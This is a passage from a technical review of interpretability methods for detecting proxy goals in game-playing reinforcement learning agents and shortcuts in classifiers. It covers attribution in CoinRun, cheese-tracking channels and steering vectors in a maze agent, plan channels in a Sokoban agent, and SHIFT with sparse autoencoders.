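On ordinary levels the coin and the end wall come into view together, so training doesn't determine how the network divides credit between them. Simplifying the display made this harder to notice. When Hilton and colleagues reduced the layer's activations to 16 features, they labelled one "Long left-facing wall", which fits the wall at the end of a level. When they reduced the attributions to only four features, the labels were a buzzsaw, a coin, an enemy moving left, and an agent or enemy moving right. The simplest display therefore showed the coin but left out the wall feature, which could have served as the proxy.

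The display also explained the critic's estimate by default, although the actor chooses the actions. Hilton and colleagues' method works on any output of the network, including the action probabilities, so the display could have explained those instead. Finding a feature in layers that the actor and critic share doesn't show that the actor uses it. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the actor needs features for choosing actions, while the critic needs features for predicting reward. If the critic's part of the training signal dominates, the shared layers may become better suited to predicting reward than to choosing actions.

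The difference grows when the actor and critic have separate networks. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) measured what information each network's features carried in agents trained on Procgen games. With separate networks, the critic's features carried 35% more information about which training level the agent was in than a shared network's features did, and the actor's carried 20% less. Information about which action the agent had taken between two frames rose by 23% in the actor and fell by 48% in the critic. A designer who reads only the critic of such an agent is reading different features from the ones that produce its actions.

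Applying attribution to the actor might not have revealed the proxy goal either, because "move right" is not an object on the screen. Take a simplified actor whose preference for going right over going left is

$$r(x) = b + h(A(x)), \qquad h(0) = 0$$

Here $b$ is a constant preference for going right, and $h(A(x))$ is an adjustment that depends on the layer's activations, for example to avoid a buzzsaw. Integrated gradients divides up the difference between the output on this frame and the output at zero activation:

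$$r(x) - b = h(A(x))$$

The constant $b$ cancels out, so no feature receives any attribution for it. Attribution would show the obstacles that make the agent change course, but not its underlying tendency to go right, which is the whole proxy goal in this example. A real agent's tendency may not be perfectly constant, but the more constant it is, the less of it attribution can show.

### Tests on other game agents

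Researchers had already questioned how much such methods explain about game agents. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed the use of saliency maps, another name for importance maps, and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers. Only three of the claims had further experimental evidence, and for one of those the evidence was more saliency maps.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of this kind, using versions of Atari games in which they could change the state of the game. In Breakout, agents are famous for digging a tunnel through the bricks and sending the ball through it. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent aims at it. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, it weakened when they moved the bricks to the left and grew stronger when they moved them to the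 right, so it depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, attribution maps seemed to highlight enemies more strongly when they were close to the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no substantial relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and how strongly it was highlighted, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on the maps. The researchers had thought of a sensible pattern and then seen it in the maps.

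The displayed score in Amidar gave a more mixed result. The maps often highlighted it as strongly as the player's character, although the score has no bearing on where to move. Atrey and colleagues tried resetting it at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, holding it constant, and making it count down. The agent earned less reward under these changes, often because it died early. The highlighting hardly changed between alterations, although some damaged the agent's play more than others. The maps had highlighted something that affected the agent's play and was worth testing, but they gave little indication of what the agent did with it.

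In Pong, saliency maps led researchers to a good suspicion but did not identify the proxy feature. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes an agent that beat the computer opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the maps highlighted little except the agent's own paddle, and did not highlight even the ball. The researchers took this as evidence that the agent had overfitted to that particular opponent. This was close to the shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues later found, which relied on the opponent's paddle, but the 2017 maps did not highlight that paddle. Delfosse and colleagues' maps did, along with everything else that moved. They found the shortcut by reading the decision rules of an agent built for inspection, then confirmed it by hiding the opponent.

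Saliency maps can work well when the shortcut is a separate object that nobody expects an agent to need. In the 2017 study, as recounted in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers also added a visible hint to the screen, correlated with the best action. An agent trained with the hint played well, but the maps showed that it was basing its decisions on the hint. This was a success, though the researchers had added the hint themselves and knew what to look for.

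### Tests with planted shortcuts

What matters for a pilot agent is whether a person can find a shortcut without knowing what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this on image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as X-rays of children's hands. They counted a model as relying on the added signal if inserting it into other images changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as clean if this happened less than 10% of the time.

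When Adebayo and colleagues knew about the tag and gave the models images containing it, attribution maps usually highlighted it. But the maps also highlighted it for models that ignored it. The team scored each map by its visual similarity to one that highlights only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For integrated gradients on photographs of dogs, maps from models that relied on the tag averaged 0.79, and those from clean models averaged 0.77. The gap was wider on the hand X-rays, at 0.67 against 0.46. None of the methods reliably detected reliance on the blur, which has no clear outline to highlight.

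They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew that the model might rely on spurious signals. The table gives the median answers for a model that did rely on a spurious signal.

| What participants saw | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about possible shortcuts |
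|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for concepts chosen in advance | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model unless they knew about the possible shortcuts and saw scores for specific concepts. The attribution maps still had some value, since uninformed participants gave a clean model a median of 4. A designer who treated mild doubt as a reason to run more tests would have benefited somewhat from them.

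Later work disagrees about how general this failure is. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it evaluates methods by comparing explanations from models with and without the shortcut. A difference between the two sets shows that the explanations contain some evidence of the shortcut, but a designer with one pilot agent has no clean agent to compare it with. But in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 flaws in image models and tried 16 attribution tools, which often failed to reveal the flaws even on images containing the trigger. They recommend tools that generate their own images instead of relying on a dataset, but such images came out as clouds of colour on the CoinRun agent.

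Attribution also has a mathematical limit, because two models can give an input the same attribution but respond differently when it changes slightly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Complete means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. Linear means that if the features don't interact, each one's attribution is what it would get on its own. For example, take two models with a single input, $f_1(z) = z$ and $f_2(z) = \min(2z, 1)$. At $z = 1$, measured from a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives the input an attribution of 1 in both models. But a small decrease in $z$ lowers the output of $f_1$ and leaves the output of $f_2$ unchanged.

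Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist in any moderately rich class of models, including ordinary neural networks. Suppose someone sees an attribution $v$ and answers "sensitive" with probability $p(v)$ when asked whether the model is sensitive to a feature. If a sensitive model and an insensitive one share the same $v$, the chance of being right is $p(v)$ for the first and $1 - p(v)$ for the second. The two chances add up to 1, just as they would if the person guessed without looking at the attribution. This is a worst-case result, and the networks that training produces could be easier to interpret, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times on suitably altered inputs.

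The most encouraging recent result comes from audio classifiers. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a method for finding sounds that recur in the explanations of a classifier's decisions. The researchers planted five spurious correlations in training data, and the models learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly named three of the four and raised no false alarms, but it described the fourth, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. Combining many explanations may therefore work better than having a person look at maps one by one. However, these shortcuts were all audible events, so the result offers little help with a proxy such as "move right".

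### Using attribution to decide what to test

Attribution is still useful for suggesting experiments, though it can't replace them. Atrey and colleagues reach the same conclusion and recommend turning each map into a claim that an experiment could refute. The claim should name the highlighted object, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and the behaviour that should follow. For CoinRun, the claim would be that the coin is highlighted because the agent has learned to recognize coins, and that the agent therefore moves towards them. The obvious test is to move the coin and see whether the agent still goes to it.

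Hilton and colleagues' toy example of the coin and the wall came close to this experiment. A designer who used that example as a list of things to separate would have discovered the proxy goal without better tools.

Work on text classifiers shows how to make the second step routine. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose surface patterns in the training text, such as the presence of the word "never", and keeps those that are statistically associated with a label. It then edits sentences to remove each pattern while preserving their meaning, and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. Of ten patterns tested on classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, BERT relied on nine and a related model, RoBERTa, on six. In a separate task, judging whether reviews are positive, the test found no patterns that the model relied on. A correlation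 in the training data is therefore only a candidate shortcut, and so is an object that attribution highlights.

A designer who can build altered levels can run the agent on them without looking inside it first, so attribution is useful only if it helps the designer find useful alterations they would otherwise have missed. It did this for the score in Amidar, which few people would have thought to change, but not for the opponent's paddle in Pong, and it can't be expected to for an agent that simply goes right. To catch that kind of proxy, the designer has to ask what stayed the same in every training level, which the designer can answer from the level generator alone.

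## How a maze-solving agent represents its target

The CoinRun agents ran past the coin almost every time, but Langosco and colleagues also trained agents that failed only sometimes, in a game called Maze. The agent controls a mouse that starts in the bottom left corner of a randomly generated maze and earns a reward when it reaches a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese always lay near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner instead. Some part of the network must therefore keep track of the cheese, and researchers can look for that part.

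In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a representation of the target in a network with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. The network has no memory and receives a picture of the whole maze at every step. Langosco and colleagues had trained it for 200 million time steps on 100,000 mazes, all with the cheese within the top right 5 by 5 squares. Mini and colleagues chose it because they knew it misgeneralized. Like Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun agent, it was a fully trained agent rather than a pilot.

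### When the agent goes for the cheese

In many mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the agent's route doesn't show which one it is pursuing. Mini and colleagues kept only mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. They also dropped mazes with the cheese in the region where it appeared during training, which left 5,239 mazes. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

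To find out what tipped the balance, they fitted a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{reaches cheese}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 d_1 + \beta_2 d_2 + \beta_3 d_3)}}$$

Here $d_1$ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square, $d_2$ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and $d_3$ is the straight-line distance between them. All three coefficients are negative, so the agent is less likely to reach the cheese as any of these distances grows. The regression was right on 82.4% of held-out mazes, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the agent reaches the cheese.

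The effect of $d_3$ is odd because a mouse can't walk through walls, so an agent that maximizes reward should be affected only by the number of steps. This agent also seems to be drawn to cheese that is close in a straight line. Mini and colleagues are more cautious about this effect than about the effect of the number of steps, because the two distances are strongly correlated. However, the signs of the coefficients stayed the same across 2,000 random splits of the data.

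The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9%, while dropping either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. The team had first described the project in a blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues, 2023), which shows the effect in two mazes. The mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner in one maze, but won't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner in the other.

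The agent's behavior is more complicated than "go to the corner" in place of "go to the cheese". In some mazes it goes to neither and settles in a dead end. A commenter on the original post also pointed out that going to the corner would not have earned full reward in training, because the cheese could be on any free square in the region. The agent had to get to the region and then find the cheese, so training rewarded it for recognizing cheese, but not for looking for it far from the corner.

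### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues concentrated on a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid, which makes 32,768 activations. When they moved the cheese around a maze, the pattern of activations in eleven channels moved with it. Channel 55, for example, had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere.

A channel could follow the cheese without affecting what the agent does, or carry other information as well. Resampling tests for both. The researchers record the activations of the eleven channels on a second maze, then run the network on the original maze with those channels' activations replaced by the recorded ones. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's location, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change what the agent does, however different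 the walls are. Activations from a maze with the cheese somewhere else should make the agent act as if the cheese were in that other place.

Across 200 mazes, replacements with a different cheese location changed the agent's most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% for replacements with the same location. Mini and colleagues conclude that the channels affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location, and weakly through something else.

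An earlier, less clear version of the test averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes and compared the eleven channels with eleven others chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location made a difference only for the cheese channels, as expected. But replacing these channels disturbed the agent more than replacing the others, even when the location was the same. That shouldn't have happened if they carried only the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues suspect that the channels they picked had an unusually large influence on the agent. Averaging over all squares also dilutes any effect, since most corridors have only one sensible way to go.

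### Steering the agent by editing activations

If the network uses a channel to locate the cheese, a false value in that channel should send the agent to the wrong place. Mini and colleagues chose a square in the maze and set the single activation corresponding to it in channel 55 to +5.5, a large positive value. The agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit did not always work, but the agent does not always go to real cheese either.

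To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated how readily the agent would walk straight to each square. These mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest path to any square. If that path takes $t$ steps, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct action at step $i$, the normalized path probability is

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

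This is the geometric mean of the probabilities along the path, so a long path doesn't score lower just for being long. On 13 by 13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55, and 0.695 with smaller edits to all eleven channels. These figures are easy to overrate, because if the probability were 0.695 at every step, the agent would have less than a 3% chance of walking a ten-step path without a wrong move or pause, though it could still arrive after a detour.

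The effect of an edit depended strongly on the square's location. Edits worked best on or near the route from the start to the top right corner and less well farther from it, though they raised the probability at every distance compared with the unedited agent. Edits to the eleven cheese channels therefore competed with a pull towards the corner that those channels did not explain.

Placing real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits did. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits, which they did not find. This is plausible, and it would fit with Hilton and colleagues' finding that removing a buzzsaw feature only partly blinded their agent to buzzsaws. But some of the shortfall may come from the edits themselves, which were crude. The 16 by 16 grid doesn't line up exactly with the squares of the maze, and one large number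 is a poor copy of the pattern that real cheese produces.

### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Another way to steer the agent is to add or subtract the difference between two runs of the network. Let $A(m, c, s)$ be the layer's activations in maze $m$, with the cheese at $c$ and the mouse at $s$. The cheese vector compares the same maze with and without cheese while the mouse is at its starting square $s_0$:

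$$v = A(m, c, s_0) - A(m, \varnothing, s_0)$$

Suppose the layer had only two activations, equal to (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it. The cheese vector would be the difference, (1, 1). If the activations were (2, 5) later in the same maze, subtracting the vector would change them to (1, 4), and the rest of the network would use those values.

Subtracting the vector at the starting square trivially gives the activations of a maze without cheese. Once the agent has moved, the subtraction isn't guaranteed to give a sensible result. Yet across 100 mazes, it greatly reduced the probability that the agent would turn towards the cheese at the decision square. According to the original post, random changes of a similar size made the agent's behaviour incoherent instead.

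Turner (2023), in *Maze-solving agents*, made a similar vector for the corner. Grietzer had noticed that the agent was drawn more strongly to the top right when an open path led to the extreme corner of the grid. Turner opened such a path in a copy of a maze and subtracted the agent's activations in the original from those in the copy. Adding the resulting vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner, even in mazes where it normally stopped short. The vector often worked in other mazes, although one from a small maze could send the agent to the middle of a large one. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once.

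Neither vector worked in reverse. Adding the cheese vector did not make the agent seek cheese more strongly, and subtracting the top-right vector did not make it less likely to go to the corner. Turner could not explain this. The second failure matters when looking for proxy goals, because subtracting the top-right vector was the obvious way to switch the proxy off. Turner also had to know about the corner beforehand to choose which two mazes to compare when constructing that vector.

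The result also holds for networks other than the one the team picked. Turner tried the cheese vector on the other agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained, each with the cheese in a corner region of a different size. It worked on every agent that ever went out of its way for cheese, which was all of them except the one trained with the cheese always on the top right square.

### Does a channel hold a belief or a goal?

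The team described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A reader of the original post objected that the channel might only encode where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change the agent's beliefs about the maze, so a channel that changes when the cheese moves looks more like a belief than a goal.

A simplified agent shows what is at stake. Let $\hat{c}$ be the location of the cheese according to the network's activations, and let the attraction of each square $s$ be

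$$u(s) = w_1\,[s = \hat{c}] + w_2\,[s = \text{corner}]$$

A bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Changing $\hat{c}$ moves one of the two targets, so it redirects the agent whenever $w_1$ is large enough. But the edit doesn't change the two weights, which determine whether the agent prefers cheese or corners. A designer looking for a proxy goal needs to know about $w_2$, the weight on corners.

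The team replied that the cheese channels aren't interchangeable. Editing channels 88 and 55 had similar effects, but channel 42 influenced the agent only in certain parts of the maze. Each channel might therefore feed a separate process that seeks cheese under slightly different conditions. The team also replied that a motivation has to be made of simpler parts. On this view, "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the agent to a place that normally contains cheese, so a signal for the cheese's location is part of the motivation.

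The critic accepted that motivations are made of simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable agent. Such an agent might respond to a false belief with a complicated, unpredictable plan. The team largely agreed, and did not consider this kind of steering practical for very advanced systems. It was mainly interested in how training produces motivations.

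The team's own experiments mostly support the belief reading. Subtracting the cheese vector often made the agent act exactly as if the cheese were absent, though not in every maze. The vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. If subtracting the vector lowered the agent's desire for cheese, it should have worked wherever the cheese was, and adding the vector should have strengthened the desire. Adding it changed nothing, which makes sense if the vector mainly encodes the presence of cheese at a certain spot, because the network can already detect the cheese.

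*High-level interpretability* (2023) describes a search for goals in the same family of agents that ran into the same problem using probes, which are small models trained to predict something about the maze from a network's activations. In the middle and later layers, probes located the cheese more accurately in an agent that pursued cheese than in one that had learned to go to the corner or in an untrained network. In mazes that also contained a red gem, the cheese-seeking agent's later layers carried little information about the gem. Probing is a reasonable test of which object an agent uses, but it can't distinguish an agent that seeks cheese from one that avoids it, since both need to represent the cheese's location. Steering can, because the edited agent either approaches the false location or stays away.

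Probes could not show whether an agent was heading for the top-right corner, because the corner's location could be read from every network, including the untrained one. Cheese is easy to tie to a goal because a network that doesn't need its location can discard it, but every maze-solver needs the shape of the maze, whatever its goal.

### Channels that point to the old corner

A later project on Mini and colleagues' network came closer to finding the proxy by examining the last convolutional layer, just before the dense layers that choose an action. The researcher built two mazes that differed in a single wall, so that the way to the cheese was up in one and right in the other, and compared the layer's activations. The sum of channel 121's activations was high when the way to the cheese was up and low otherwise. Other channels behaved the same way for other directions, such as channel 73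 for right.

In mazes with the cheese in its training region, these labels were almost perfect. When channel 73 was strongly active at a decision square, the cheese was to the right in 98% of mazes, and the agent went right in 98%. When the cheese was outside that region and the channel was strongly active, the agent still went right in 98% of mazes, but the cheese was to the right in only 33%. In the rest, going right led to the corner. The two groups of mazes also differed in how far the decision square was from the cheese, so the size of the drop from 98% to 33% is uncertain.

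The researcher then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where a tendency to go up would usually hurt performance. The agent found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% before the edit. So the channel contributed to the misgeneralization, but it was one of many contributors, since several other channels in the layer also pointed in particular directions.

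These channels are the closest thing to a proxy feature anyone has found in this network. But someone who studied channel 121 only in training mazes would have labelled it "the way to the cheese is up", and every example would have supported that label. Its other meaning appears only when the cheese and the corner lie in different directions. Hilton and colleagues' coin feature had the same problem, and looking at a later layer does not solve it.

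### An agent with several targets

Mini and colleagues found separate channels for the cheese, but an agent with more than one target may not have a channel for each. A master's project at the University of Cape Town studied Heist, another Procgen game, in which the agent collects up to three keys to open locks on its way to a gem. The keys always come in the order blue, green, red. The network had five convolutional layers, like Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun network, and trained for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels.

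In a test level with no locks, the agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first 93% of the time. It had learned to follow the usual order even when the keys were useless, much as Langosco and colleagues' agent collected surplus keys in Keys and Chests.

The researcher put each of the four objects at the same place in a simple maze and compared the activations. The same channels responded to all of them. As the agent walked towards the object, the average activations in these channels rose and fell almost identically for all four (the correlations averaged 0.96 in one layer and 0.93 in another). Their overall level, however, was different for each object. Adding the same constant to every activation in a layer changed the agent's target. With a constant of +4.8, the agent went to the green key first 94% of the time, and with −5.8, it went to the red key 52%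 of the time.

Strongly negative activations seem to mark the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. They rise towards zero as it collects each object. Raising all the activations therefore resembles a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone, though this doesn't explain why lowering them leads the agent to the red key. When the researcher set the activations to zero in chosen regions, the agent avoided those regions, whichever object was there.

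A search of this network for a "blue key channel" would have found none. It isn't clear whether the difference from the cheese agent comes from having several targets or from the smaller network. The results come mostly from one checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training. The negative markings also appeared at other checkpoints, but the details of individual channels changed. A list of channel labels made on a pilot agent might therefore be useless for the full run, even if both agents used the same general scheme.

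### Plans in a Sokoban agent

An agent that plans has to represent what it is going to do as well as where things are, which gives inspectors another kind of signal to read. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found such signals in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so thinking ahead helps. The agent's network is recurrent, meaning it carries activations over from one step to the next.

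Of the 96 channels examined, 59 hold parts of the agent's planned route. In each of these path channels, a high value at a square means that a box or the agent itself will later move from that square in the channel's direction. The network builds a plan by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase it, so another can replace it.

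To test whether these path channels matter, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information the channels had carried over from the previous step but still let them respond to the current screen. The share of puzzles solved dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also repeated the test on 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the share dropped by 41.3%.

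They also edited channels to change the action the agent was about to take. For box movements, editing the channels succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 83% for edits based on probes. For the agent's own movements, the rates were 53% for channel edits and 21% for probe-based edits. They attribute the difference to probes giving weight to any channel that correlates with the plan, including channels that don't affect it. A designer who relies on probes could therefore mistake a channel that has no effect on the plan for the proxy feature.

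Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels work partly like an internal value function, since targets strengthen a path, obstacles weaken it, and the network selects the strongest one. They call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. Its goal is close to the training reward but not identical. Training subtracted 0.1 points for every step, yet the path channels do not represent path length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because a shorter path connects to its target sooner. By exploiting this, Taufeeque and colleagues got the agent to take the longer of two paths.

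In ordinary play, "take the path that connects first" and "take the shortest path" nearly always agree, so the agent's rule resembles a proxy goal but is harmless. Researchers found where the two rules diverge by working out how the network computes its plan, which is rare. They found similar mechanisms in four more networks trained from different random starting points, so studying one training run may help us learn about another. However, all five networks had the same design, and none was a lower-compute version of another.

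### Which factor a designer would have varied

The maze agent failed to reach the cheese in more than a quarter of the new mazes where it had to choose. A designer who had inspected it using only training mazes would have found reassuring evidence: eleven channels that follow the cheese and, later in the network, channels that indicate the way to it. The agent does track the cheese and use that information, but these findings would not have revealed its failures in new mazes.

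The simple regression on the agent's behaviour was a more direct guide to what training should have varied than anything inside the network. Its best predictor was the distance between the cheese and the corner, and during training the cheese was always in the corner region. The length of the route to the cheese already varied a great deal, because training mazes ranged from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, so varying it further would have helped little. The regression could show the importance of the cheese's distance from the corner only because the researchers had already moved the cheese.

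A designer who could not move the cheese might still have learned about the agent's goal by removing it. In mazes without cheese, the unedited agent favoured squares near the route to the top right corner. A goal of reaching cheese would not explain that preference, and a designer could observe it without access to the network.

Steering can also imitate levels that the generator can't produce. By editing channel 55, a designer could have tried to make the agent act as if the cheese were in each part of the maze in turn, and would have noticed that the edits had less effect away from the route to the corner. That would have been a good reason to try placing the cheese elsewhere in training, but not proof of a proxy goal, because an edit can also fail when it reaches only some of the cheese circuits.

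## Finding and removing spurious features with sparse autoencoders

No single channel of the Heist agent represented a particular key or the gem, and language model researchers ran into the same problem early on. Anthropic (2023) argued that the single neuron is the wrong unit to study because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

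The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a particular combination of many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover those directions. In 2024, researchers used one to remove a shortcut from a text classifier without any labelled examples that broke the correlation the shortcut relied on. A designer who doesn't know which proxy to look for also lacks such examples.

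### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $x$ be the list of activations at one place in the network. An encoder turns it into a much longer list of feature strengths $f$, most of which are zero, and a decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the original:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W x + c), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i v_i + b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $v_i$ is a direction of length 1 that belongs to feature $i$, and $b$ and $c$ are constants. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

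$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. No one specifies in advance which features the autoencoder should find.

For example, suppose the activations are $x = (3, 4)$. Two features along the axes can reconstruct this with strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of $7\lambda$. A single feature along $(0.6, 0.8)$ can reconstruct it with strength 5, for a penalty of $5\lambda$. If this pattern is common, training therefore favours the single feature, which is correct when the pattern is one concept spread over two neurons.

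That result is wrong if the 3 comes from a coin and the 4 from the wall behind it. When the coin and wall always appear together in the same proportions, one combined feature gives a lower loss than two separate ones. An autoencoder trained on ordinary CoinRun levels could therefore merge the intended goal and the proxy into a single feature, even if the agent's network represents them separately.

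### Estimating what a feature does

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained autoencoders throughout Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. They used about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text and gave each autoencoder 64 features for every number in the activation vector. The autoencoders still failed to reproduce between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations. The researchers kept this remainder as an error term, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but can't be interpreted.

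To find the features that matter for a task, they chose a number $m$ that depends on the model's output, such as a classifier's loss. The effect of a feature on input $x$ is the change in $m$ when somebody sets that feature to zero:

$$\mathrm{IE}_i(x) = m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x) \;\approx\; -f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

Measuring this exactly would take a separate run of the model for every feature. The approximation on the right uses gradients, so it covers many features at once. If a feature has strength 2 and the loss changes at a rate of −0.3 as the strength rises, removing the feature should raise the loss by about 0.6, which means the feature was helping.

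The approximation is inaccurate when a response levels off, as it did for attribution in CoinRun. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between the feature's actual strength and zero. Hilton and colleagues used nearly the same calculation, but with the opposite sign and with channels instead of autoencoder features. When Marks and colleagues compared their estimates with exact measurements, the approximation without averaging was generally accurate but underestimated effects in the earliest parts of the network. Averaging corrected much of this error.

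### SHIFT on professional biographies

Marks and colleagues named their method for removing shortcuts SHIFT, short for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. They tested it on short professional biographies, where the task is to tell professors from nurses. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could get all the answers right by going on gender alone. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations, without changing the language model, and then took these steps:

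1. They estimated each feature's effect on the classifier's loss, using only the training biographies, and kept the features whose effect passed a threshold. This left 67.
2. They inspected each of the 67 by reading the passages of general text where it was strongest and checking which words became more or less likely when they removed it. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession. One of these responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely. Among the features they kept was one that responded to nursing words such as "RN".
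3. They set the 55 irrelevant features to zero.
4. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same biographies with those features still missing.

The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table shows how often each classifier gave the person's actual profession and how often it gave the profession paired with the person's gender in training. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% in the second column. The last column gives profession accuracy for the group where it was lowest.

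| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Limited to similarity with 20 chosen keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
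| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT removed most of the classifier's dependence on gender, and with retraining the classifier nearly matched one trained on balanced data. Choosing features by human judgement worked as well as choosing them with gender labels, and better for the worst-performing group.

The first two columns show what the edit cost. Let $p$ be the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, the kinds of people in the training set, and $q$ the accuracy on the other two groups. For the familiar groups, the right profession and the matching gender are the same answer, and for the other groups they are opposite answers. Hence

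$$\text{profession} = \frac{p + q}{2}, \qquad \text{gender} = \frac{p + (100 - q)}{2}$$

For the original classifier, this gives $p = 99.3$ and $q = 24.5$. After SHIFT, before any retraining, $p = 92.5$ and $q = 84.5$. Accuracy on the unfamiliar groups rose by 60 percentage points, and accuracy on the familiar groups fell by about 7. Someone testing only on biographies like those in the training set would have seen only the fall.

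### What SHIFT needs in place of labels

Nearly all earlier methods for removing shortcuts use some labelled examples where the shortcut and the right answer disagree. SHIFT doesn't need such examples, and it worked here even though gender and profession coincided perfectly. The equivalent in CoinRun would be finding the proxy without any levels with a moved coin, and without suspecting the wall beforehand.

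The method does need a person to recognize which features are irrelevant. Marks and colleagues made those judgements themselves, after building the correlation with gender into the data, so their success doesn't show how well someone unaware of the correlation would do. Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations helped people reject a flawed model mainly when those people already knew it might have learned a shortcut. Gender is also an easy case, because most people would agree that it shouldn't determine whether somebody is classified as a nurse. A feature for walls in CoinRun would look legitimate, since the character has to get over walls.

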